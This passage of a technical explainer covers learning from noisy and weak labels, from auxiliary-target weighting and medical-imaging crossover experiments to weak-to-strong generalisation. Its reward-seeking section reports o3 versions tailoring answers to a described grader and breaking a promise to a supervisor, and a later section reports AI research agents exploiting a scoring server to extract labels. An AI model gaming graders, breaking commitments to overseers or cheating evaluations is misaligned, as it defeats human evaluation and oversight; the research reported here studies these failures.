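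A weak real signal is different because *s* varies with the input. To predict it, the model has to represent whatever *s* depends on, so the middle term pushes the shared features in a consistent direction. This helps if the main task needs the same features and has too few labels for the model to learn them. If the two tasks need different features, the auxiliary objective competes for the model's capacity. Whether the tasks need the same features is also a question for brain recordings, which researchers have used as auxiliary targets for language models.

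### How much weight should the noisy target get?

The simplest case is one in which both targets measure the same quantity with independent errors. The best weight for each squared error is then inversely proportional to its noise variance, so

*β* = (main noise variance)/(auxiliary noise variance).

If the auxiliary noise has ten times the standard deviation of the main noise, *β* should be 0.01. With 1,000 targets of each kind, the auxiliary ones then add only as much information as 10 more main targets, which reduces the variance of the estimate by about 1%. Weighting both kinds equally would make the variance 25 times what it would be without the auxiliary targets. With 1,000 main targets and 100,000 auxiliary ones, the correct weight would double the effective sample size.

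For binary labels flipped with probability *e*, the noise variance after rescaling is 4*e*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)². It rises from 5.25 at *e* = 0.3 to 99 at *e* = 0.45, so the weight on the auxiliary target should fall about nineteenfold. The weight should be lower still if the auxiliary target measures something slightly different from the main one, because more data won't average that difference away.

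Developers rarely know these variances, so they choose the weight that gives the best main-task performance on held-out clean labels. The weights they try should include zero.

### The shuffled-target control

If adding a noisy auxiliary target improves a model, the cause could be the information in the target or the regularising effect of the noise. To separate the two, researchers can run a shuffled-target control, in which they randomly reassign the targets to different inputs and repeat the training. Shuffling keeps the targets' average, spread and class frequencies but removes their connection to the inputs.

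Suppose a model scores 80% on the main task alone and 82% with the real auxiliary targets. The shuffled run then determines what the extra two points mean:

| Score with shuffled targets | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 80% | The information in the targets accounts for the gain |
| 81% | Information and regularisation each account for about half |
| 82% | Regularisation accounts for the gain |

Comparing training on the real targets only with training on shuffled ones can mislead. If the model scores 80% with the real targets, 78% with the shuffled ones, and 80% without training on either, the real targets contain information, but training on them didn't improve the model.

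The shuffled targets should stay fixed during training, as real targets normally do, because reshuffling on every pass would add the fresh noise described above. If the targets come from several people or sources, shuffling within each source tests whether they contain information beyond the differences between sources. Training with real targets and training with shuffled targets need the same amount of tuning and several random starts each, since many of the gains in this section are under one percentage point.

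Several experiments have used related designs. The random-label experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues worked like a complete shuffle of the main targets. Chen and colleagues did a partial shuffle by swapping some captions, and the small gains on familiar tasks can't have come from information in the swapped captions. In reinforcement learning, random rewards have improved some language models' performance at mathematics, so experiments there need a similar control.

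Peer loss is a training method that subtracts the loss on randomly paired inputs and labels from the loss on the real pairs, so fitting what the two have in common, such as the overall class frequencies, doesn't improve the result. In tests by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, peer loss reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for ordinary training and 75.0% for label smoothing.

If shuffled targets help as much as real ones, there is no reason to buy real ones for that task. Label smoothing, fresh random label flips or randomly generated targets could provide a similar benefit at almost no cost.

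## What happens when the errors are systematic?

A model trained on systematically wrong labels learns the errors too, and more labels from the same source only make it reproduce those errors more faithfully. Such labels can still be useful when clean ones are scarce, because a model that copies a mediocre labeller is better than one trained on almost nothing. Beyond a certain number of clean labels, called the crossover point, adding the flawed ones makes the model worse.

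### Why more labels don't help

A model trained only on labels from labeller B, who takes every sarcastic review literally, approaches B's 70% accuracy and stays there, because each new label follows B's rule.

Mixing in some clean labels may not change this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clean labels and 10,000 from B. Since 30% of reviews are sarcastic, the combined data contains 300 sarcastic reviews with the right label and 3,000 with the wrong one. A model that predicts the most common label for each kind of review will get the sarcastic ones wrong, even if training on the 1,000 clean labels alone would have gotten most of them right. B's labels are as good as clean ones on plain reviews, so adding them improves overall accuracy only if it fixes more mistakes on plain reviews than it causes on sarcastic ones.

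### A formula for the crossover point

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, describe this trade-off with a formula for the error of a model trained on *n* clean labels and *m* weak ones:

error = *α*/(*n* + *λm*)^*β* + *δ*/(1 + *γn*)^*ρ* + *ε*.

The first term is the variance, the error from having too few examples. Both clean and weak labels reduce it. One weak label reduces it as much as *λ* clean labels do, so *n* + *λm* is an effective sample size. The constant *α* sets the size of this term, and *β* sets how fast it shrinks.

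The second term is the bias, which comes from the labeller's systematic errors. Only clean labels reduce it, at a speed that depends on *γ* and *ρ*. The constant *δ* is the bias of a model trained almost entirely on weak labels. The bias is smaller with fewer weak labels in the mix, and zero with none. The last term, *ε*, is the error that no amount of data removes. If the labeller's errors were random, the second term would be zero, and extra weak labels would never do harm on average.

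The crossover point comes from comparing two extreme cases. A model trained only on clean labels has no bias from the labeller, so its error is *α*/*n*^*β* + *ε*. A model trained on a few clean labels and a huge number of weak ones has almost no variance, so its error is *δ* + *ε*. The two are equal when *α*/*n*^*β* = *δ*, which gives

*n*\* = (*α*/*δ*)^(1/*β*).

The crossover comes when the clean labels alone produce a model as good as the labeller. With *α* = 1, *β* = ½ and *δ* = 0.1, this takes 10² = 100 clean labels. Halving the labeller's bias would raise the number to 20² = 400.

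The full formula fits the experiments below better than the variance term alone. On chest X-rays, for example, it accounts for 86% of the variation in scores instead of 66%. But it would fit somewhat better anyway because it has more adjustable constants. On skin images, the fitted *λ* was 1.46 for one network and 3.84 for another, which would make a weak label worth more than a clean one. The fitted constants are therefore best not taken literally, but this doesn't affect the crossover points, which can be read directly from the models' scores.

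### Crossovers in three sets of medical images

In these experiments, Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, as the labeller. They gave it short descriptions, such as one for a malignant lesion and one for a benign lesion, and derived the weak label from how well each description matched the image. They then trained small image classifiers on mixtures of clean and weak labels, three times for each mixture.

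The results are AUC scores, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The first set consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, half of which show cancer. BiomedCLIP labels 72.8% of them correctly and has an AUC of about 0.84. The table gives the AUC of the trained classifiers.

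| Clean labels | No weak labels | 1,000 weak | 5,000 weak | 50,000 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| 500 | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.874 |

With only ten clean labels, adding weak labels makes a nearly useless classifier perform as well as the labeller. With 100 or more clean labels, adding any amount of weak labels makes the classifier worse, and larger amounts usually do more harm. Adding 50,000 weak labels to 5,000 clean ones lowers the AUC from 0.970 to 0.874, which means the classifier ranks 12.6% of pairs wrongly instead of 3.0% and does about as well as one trained on 100 clean labels alone.

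The formula gives a similar crossover point. If *ε* is zero, the clean-only scores at 100 and 5,000 labels imply that *α* is about 0.76 and *β* is about 0.38. The labeller's AUC implies that *δ* is 0.16, so *n*\* is about 60. This is between 50 clean labels, where adding 50,000 weak labels still helps a little, and 100, where adding them hurts.

The other two sets have several labels per task, and the AUC is an average over them.

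| Images | Task | Labeller's AUC | Crossover, in clean labels | Largest gain from weak labels | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | Cancer or not | 0.84 | About 100 | +0.267 | −0.096 |
| Skin lesions | Eight diagnoses | About 0.6 | 20–50 | +0.037 | −0.140 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 labels | 0.62 | 250–500 | +0.091 | −0.076 |

Although BiomedCLIP is about equally poor at the skin and chest tasks, the crossover comes roughly ten times later for chest X-rays because a classifier learns that task more slowly from clean labels. With 100 clean labels, it reaches 0.656 on skin lesions but only 0.539 on chest X-rays, where many of the findings are rare. A mediocre labeller is therefore most useful for tasks that are slow to learn from clean labels.

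The averages also hide large differences between findings. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP only to assess whether each chest X-ray looked abnormal, then copied that result to all 15 labels. One of the 15 is "No Finding", which marks healthy patients. On that label, a classifier trained mostly on weak labels had an AUC of 0.284, far worse than guessing, and the weak labels reduced performance no matter how many clean labels were used. For pneumonia, they still helped with 5,000 clean labels. With 50 clean labels, the weak ones raised the average score by 0.091 but made the classifier worse at recognising healthy patients.

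An AUC below 0.5 is easy to fix once someone notices it, because reversing the ranking turns 0.284 into 0.716. Noticing it requires clean labels for each class, because the problem doesn't show up in the labeller's overall score.

A larger classifier didn't help much. Xu and colleagues trained six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters on the lymph-node images. With 50 or fewer clean labels, the best AUC for each network was between 0.841 and 0.865, close to the labeller's own AUC. All six could learn the labeller's rule, and the weak labels contained no better rule to learn. A student that already knows much of the task can sometimes surpass a systematically wrong teacher, as the next section explains.

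### The same error rate, with and without a pattern

Xu and colleagues also flipped clean labels at random, at BiomedCLIP's error rate, to separate the effect of the errors' pattern from that of their number. The table shows the AUC when either these labels or BiomedCLIP's own were added to 100 clean ones.

| Images | Error rate | Weak labels | AUC with the labeller's errors | AUC with random errors |
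|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 50,000 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 5,000 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 5,000 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

On the lymph-node images, random errors did far less harm than BiomedCLIP's errors. Training on 50,000 labels with random errors and just ten clean labels gave an AUC of 0.946. A classifier trained on clean labels alone needs between 1,000 and 5,000 to match that. BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels gave 0.844, which takes between 50 and 100 clean labels. The set with random errors was therefore worth at least ten times as many clean labels as BiomedCLIP's, although the two sets had the same size and error rate. The (1 − 2*e*)² rule values the set with random errors at about 10,000 clean labels, so the network didn't make full use of it.

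The gap was even larger on skin lesions, because knowing whether a lesion is malignant or benign isn't enough to tell which of eight diagnoses it has. The gap narrowed from 0.19 with 100 clean labels to 0.075 with 1,000.

On chest X-rays the order was reversed, mainly because most findings are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 of the 20 marked positive but also marks about 277 of the other 980 positive, so only 5% of the positive labels are correct. BiomedCLIP's classification of an image as abnormal is crude, but it carries some information about most findings. For consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, the AUC with 100 clean labels was 0.752 using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 using random flips.

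This reversal probably depends on the small number of weak labels. With enough randomly flipped labels, a classifier could learn to recognise a finding, because X-rays with the finding are still more likely to be labelled positive than those without it. But abnormal-or-normal judgments can't teach it to tell one finding from another, however many there are. The comparison is also inexact, because 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate in judging whether an image is abnormal, while the random flips applied that rate to each of the 15 labels separately.

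### When to add weak labels

Xu and colleagues turn the crossover point into a rule that needs no curve fitting:

1. Train a model on the clean labels alone and measure its AUC on held-out clean labels.
2. Measure the labeller's AUC on the same held-out labels.
3. Add the weak labels only if the clean-only model scores below the labeller.

For the second step, a developer can instead train a model almost entirely on weak labels and score it. Both scores then come from the same kind of model, which makes them easier to compare.

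The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 combinations of clean and weak labels on the skin and chest images, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear. These counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because the combinations share images and training runs and so aren't 42 independent tests. The labeller's score also came from a model trained on one of the combinations being predicted, the one with the fewest clean labels and the most weak ones, so one prediction in each of the four groups of experiments could not have been wrong.

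The rule is least reliable when the two scores are close. With 10 or 20 clean labels on the skin images, one random start in three could lead to a different decision from the others. A more cautious version adds weak labels only if the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. It recommended them in 11 of the 42 cases, and they helped in all 11.

In a further test, BiomedCLIP's AUC on the skin images ranged from 0.539 to 0.671 across four wordings of the descriptions it was given. Under the rule, the weak labels should be added to 100 clean ones for all four wordings, but for one wording they lowered the AUC by 0.054. With the original wording and 100 clean labels, adding 5,000 weak labels raised the AUC by 0.053 in this test but lowered it by 0.051 in the main experiment. The clean-only score was about 0.53 in one and 0.656 in the other, so differences between training runs may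 be large enough to reverse the decision. If the scores are close, it is safer to train both with and without the weak labels and compare the results.

The evidence comes from two labellers and three kinds of medical image, with training and test images from the same source, so there is little reason to expect the crossover numbers to hold for other tasks. The reasoning behind the rule is more general, and developers can apply it to each class separately. For example, a developer with 1,000 clean chest X-rays could keep the weak labels for pneumonia and drop those for "No Finding".

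Two other remedies reduce the harm without removing it. The first is to keep only the weak labels the labeling model is most confident in. On the lymph-node images, this raised the accuracy of BiomedCLIP's labels from 72.8% to 83.6% but discarded half of them. It slightly lowered the AUC with up to 20 clean labels and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with 50 or more. The second is co-teaching, a training method designed for noisy labels, in which two networks each choose the examples the other learns from, keeping those whose labels look least suspicious. With 1,000 clean and 5,000 weak labels on the skin images, co-teaching reached 0.755, compared with 0.624 for ordinary training and 0.854 for the clean labels alone. Ordinary training had reached 0.733 with the same numbers of labels in the main experiment, so much of the gain may come from a poor baseline. Methods like co-teaching detect errors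 by finding labels that don't fit the general pattern, so they tend to miss systematic errors, which are part of that pattern.

All these results come from training that counts every label equally. Giving the weak labels less weight would also soften the harm.

### Learning what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's outputs takes the place of the labeller. A model can learn a grader's systematic errors one by one, much as a classifier learns B's handling of sarcasm. A capable language model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the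 prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because, as long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then received the same programming tasks.

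*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the grader gap as

(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the other party does).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preferences. Reading about comprehensions might make a model use them more, but both copies read about them, so most of that effect cancels. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such statements as a test.

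Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less.

The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required, so it could finish only by breaking its promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

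| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause the 87% rate. Their main effect was in the other direction, as the model mostly kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended on that belief and might not last if the belief changed.

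The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In another check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please.

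These experiments didn't vary the grader's error rate, so they provide little evidence about how many grading errors it takes to produce reward-seeking. It might not take any, since a perfect grader would also give full marks to a model that acted only to get its approval. By contrast, correct labels would have solved the problem with the medical images, because those classifiers had no information about their labeller and only learned which labels went with which images. Correct grading removes the incentive to exploit a grader's mistakes, but it doesn't determine whether a model behaves well for the intended reason. User approval is another reward that a model can learn to pursue for its own sake, as discussed in a later section on human preferences.

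Reward-seeking may not grow during training in every model, though the evidence here is one person's course project. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

### Could more varied training make it worse?

Varied data is a common remedy for a model that has learned the wrong pattern. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent meant to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Putting coins in other places would have made running right a poor strategy. The same remedy may fail for a reward-seeker, because it does whatever is rewarded in each new situation.

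Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulation where the reward depended only on an action's quality. A second trait, which never affected the reward, became more common if it correlated positively with quality and less common if it correlated negatively. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 70% of the long ones earn a reward but only 50% of the short ones do. If the model's next answers resembled the rewarded ones, 58% of them would be long, even if length had nothing to do with why they were right.

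A strategy that earns rewards in many kinds of task should spread more during training than one that works in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If training is divided equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in one of them earns reward in only 1% of the training, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward throughout.

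*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The o3 experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but don't test it, because they followed one training run and didn't compare narrow with varied training.

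## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

A model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, even though many of the errors in those labels are systematic. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and it depends heavily on what the stronger model learned beforehand. The image classifiers in the previous section had learned too little about their task to outperform their labeller without a good number of clean labels. A pretrained language model may already have learned most of what it needs, in which case the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

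### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Such systems didn't exist, so the team, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on clean labels, and have it label a new set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
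3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on clean labels, to find out how well the student could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (clean-trained model − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 66% and the clean-trained model 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (66 − 60)/(75 − 60) = 0.4. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the clean-trained model has a PGR of 1.

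Random errors in the test labels shrink every gap between models by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*, so on average they cancel out of the PGR. But the PGR is unstable when the teacher and the clean-trained model have similar scores. If they are only two points apart, a random change of half a point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.25.

### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

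The experiments used models related to GPT-4. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The tasks came from 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
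| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 0.4 | PGR falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Human preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little benefit | Extra training on the text of the responses |

The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced the PGR of smaller students, whose predictions are less reliable.

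Preference data gave the worst results, although it is the kind of data developers use most directly for alignment. Burns and colleagues could not explain the difference, but the PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the student to predict the text of the requests and responses, without the preference labels. Part of the problem may therefore be that a pretrained model doesn't clearly represent what makes one response better than another.

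### Why a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, so a student can only outperform its teacher by copying it imperfectly, in a way that drops more of the teacher's errors than of its correct answers.

A student can outperform its teacher partly because the teacher's errors can be hard for the student to represent. A small model's mistakes depend on quirks of its own features that may have no simple counterpart in a larger model. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Tests with artificial errors also suggested that students improve on their teachers more when the errors are harder to imitate.

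Stopping training early can also keep the student from copying the teacher's errors. On preference data, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training set. On language tasks, stopping at the best point raised the PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end. Finding that point required clean labels, and using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop raised the PGR by only about 0.05. Held-out labels from the teacher are a poor guide because a student that copies the teacher's systematic errors scores well on them.

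The student's features can also filter out the teacher's errors, because they make the true pattern much easier to learn than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that training on the teacher's labels made the true answers easier to read from the student's internal features. A linear classifier fitted to those features with clean labels was right 72% of the time on average before the student was fine-tuned, and 78% after it was fine-tuned on the teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels gave 82%.

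### When the student's error is the square of the teacher's

A student doesn't need to be a large pretrained model to benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out these networks' errors in more detail.

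In this model the teacher has a limited number of neurons and the student has infinitely many. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its limited size. The student starts with all output weights at zero and is trained only on the teacher's predictions.

Let *L* be the teacher's mean squared error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The teacher's function is the closest its neurons can get to the target. By the geometry of least squares, this function is the sum of two parts:

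- the target itself, shrunk by a factor of 1 − *L*
- a spurious part, uncorrelated with the target, with mean square *L*(1 − *L*).

The shrinkage adds *L*² to the teacher's error and the spurious part adds *L*(1 − *L*), for a total of *L*. If *L* = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.09. A student that learned the shrunken target and none of the spurious part would then have an error of *L*² = 0.01, a tenth of its teacher's.

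Early stopping comes close to this. As in the earlier linear example, the student learns the teacher's function sooner along strong directions than along weak ones. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that the target is a wave-like pattern with a single level of complexity. The target then lies along strong directions, while most of the spurious part lies along weaker ones. A student that stops training after learning the target but before learning most of the spurious part has an error proportional to *L*². For example, with *d* input dimensions, a target of complexity 2 and a teacher with *d*³ neurons, the teacher's error falls like 1/*d* and the student's like 1/*d*². If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher and its error rises back to *L*.

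The proof assumes that the random features behave approximately like normally distributed ones. Oliveira and Paquette checked this assumption in simulations but did not prove it.

In this set-up, no stopping time can bring the student's error below *L*², where *L* is the teacher's error, because the student can't restore what the teacher's function has lost. If a nearly useless teacher has an error of 0.9, the student's error is at least 0.81, which is nearly useless too. The gain is also limited if part of the target is too complex for the teacher to represent. The student's error is then at best a constant fraction of the teacher's, whatever the stopping time.

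Classification can tolerate more error, because a prediction shrunk to a tenth of its proper size still has the right sign. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a case in which the teacher's labels become almost indistinguishable from random guesses as the problem grows, but a student trained on enough of them becomes almost perfect. The student's features have to emphasise the true pattern more than the teacher's do. If both models had the same features, the student would fail too.

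Under other conditions, a student can outperform a teacher with identical features, even without early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved this for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student beats its teacher only when the number of weak labels lies in certain ranges. In the simplest case, too few labels carry too little of the signal, while too many let the student reconstruct the teacher's function, including its noise. Random errors, by contrast, would average out with enough labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models that found the same decline when students received too many teacher labels.

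These results concern students trained from scratch, but a pretrained student can also contribute its own knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a student that learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some conditions, a student's error falls with more data as fast as any method could achieve, even if the teacher's error doesn't fall at all.

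### When the student inherits the errors

A student gains little if its teacher's errors are as easy to learn as the truth. Labeller B, for example, takes every sarcastic review literally. A large language model can recognise sarcasm, but it can also represent how a literal-minded reader would label a review, and that rule fits B's labels perfectly. With enough of B's labels, the model is likely to learn the literal rule.

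Burns and colleagues warned that their results could be too optimistic for two reasons. Models trained on human text may become very good at predicting human mistakes, but the students in these experiments had not been trained to predict the mistakes of small models. The students had also probably seen similar tasks done well during pretraining, which may not be true of tasks that no human can do.

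Spurious correlations are another source of shared errors. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Images that break the pattern, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses what happens when this group makes up a different share of the teacher's training data than of the images the teacher labels for the student.

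In one regression model, a student with enough weak labels always improves on its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's data and the student's. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. If the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data but 10% of the student's, and the minority and majority groups look different enough, the student does worse than its teacher however many labels it gets. The gain also shrinks as the two models' features become more alike.

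Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with pretrained vision models on four image datasets. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, adding minority images to the student's training set reduced the gain, even though balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. This is probably because the teacher mislabels minority images most often, so a balanced set contains more wrong labels.

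Their own remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. This loss is close to the usual −log *p* when *q* is near 0. At *q* = 1 it has the same effect as the −*p* loss described earlier, which reduces the influence of labels to which the model gives low probability. Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

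### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The main task, again based on preference data, was to decide which of two chat responses people preferred. They also tested whether the methods transferred to judging whether mathematical solutions and programs were correct.

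Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum, and reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents had no clean labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. The test set therefore guided their search, which probably inflated the final score. Some agents also exploited the server to find correct labels, by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

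Tests on other tasks are more informative, because the researchers allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method had about half that PGR. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code.

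### Modelling the teacher's errors

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and uses the estimates to correct its labels. It works as follows for a pair of responses, A and B:

1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which response is better. Compare the probabilities it gives to the answers "A" and "B", using several wordings and both orders of the responses. The average gives a prior probability *p* that A is better.
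2. Record some features of the example: the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies across wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. Let *r* be the probability that the teacher chooses A when A is better, and *f* the probability that it chooses A when B is better. Both depend on the features. Fit them so that the teacher's actual labels are as probable as possible, given that it chooses A with probability *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).
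4. Compute a corrected label with Bayes' rule. If the teacher chose A, the probability that A is better is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).
5. Fine-tune the strong model on these probabilities, after softening the uncertain ones.
6. Use the fine-tuned model's predictions to estimate the error rates again, recompute the labels and retrain. Do this twice.

Alternating between estimating the hidden true labels and refitting the model that depends on them is called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

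The table gives the corrected probability that A is better when the teacher chose A, assuming the teacher is equally accurate whichever response is better.

| Strong model's prior for A | Teacher right 90% of the time | Right 70% | Right 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The correction reverses the teacher's choice only if the strong model gives the other response a probability higher than the teacher's accuracy on such examples. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, a prior of 0.45 on the teacher's choice barely changes the label, but a prior of 0.2 reverses it.

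Estimating the error rates also requires an informative prior. If *p* is 0.5 for every pair, the teacher should choose A with probability (*r* + *f*)/2. That probability is 0.5 both for a teacher with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 and for one with *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, so the labels can't distinguish a good teacher from a poor one. On pairs with *p* = 0.9, the first teacher would choose A 82% of the time and the second 58%, so they are easy to tell apart.

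The strong model's prior must also be wrong on different examples from the teacher. Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8, and a teacher that is right 70% of the time also prefers A. The corrected probability of A is then 0.90. If B is actually better, both models have made the same mistake, and the correction has increased confidence in the wrong label.

Methods can also draw on the strong model's knowledge through its internal activations. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to better responses, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. This choice requires only one bit of information from the weak labels, so very few are needed as long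 as most are right. The method then uses agreement between the direction and the teacher to determine which examples to train on most.

Wen and colleagues tried the error-modelling method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which chat responses people found more helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but that method's PGR was 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97.

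The researchers attribute the failure to the prior. Sonnet 4's preferences between the two responses were too weak to correct many labels, much like the 0.45 row in the table. They suspect the model could judge the responses better than this test showed, because they had asked only for a one-letter answer. Letting the model reason first might have produced a stronger prior, but they did not try it.

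## How much noise can training on human preferences stand?

If about 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, a model usually loses some quality but keeps most of the benefit of training. Training can still help slightly at 45%. Errors that consistently favour one kind of response are more dangerous, because the model learns to produce that kind of response. In April 2025, a biased signal like this contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

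### From comparisons to training

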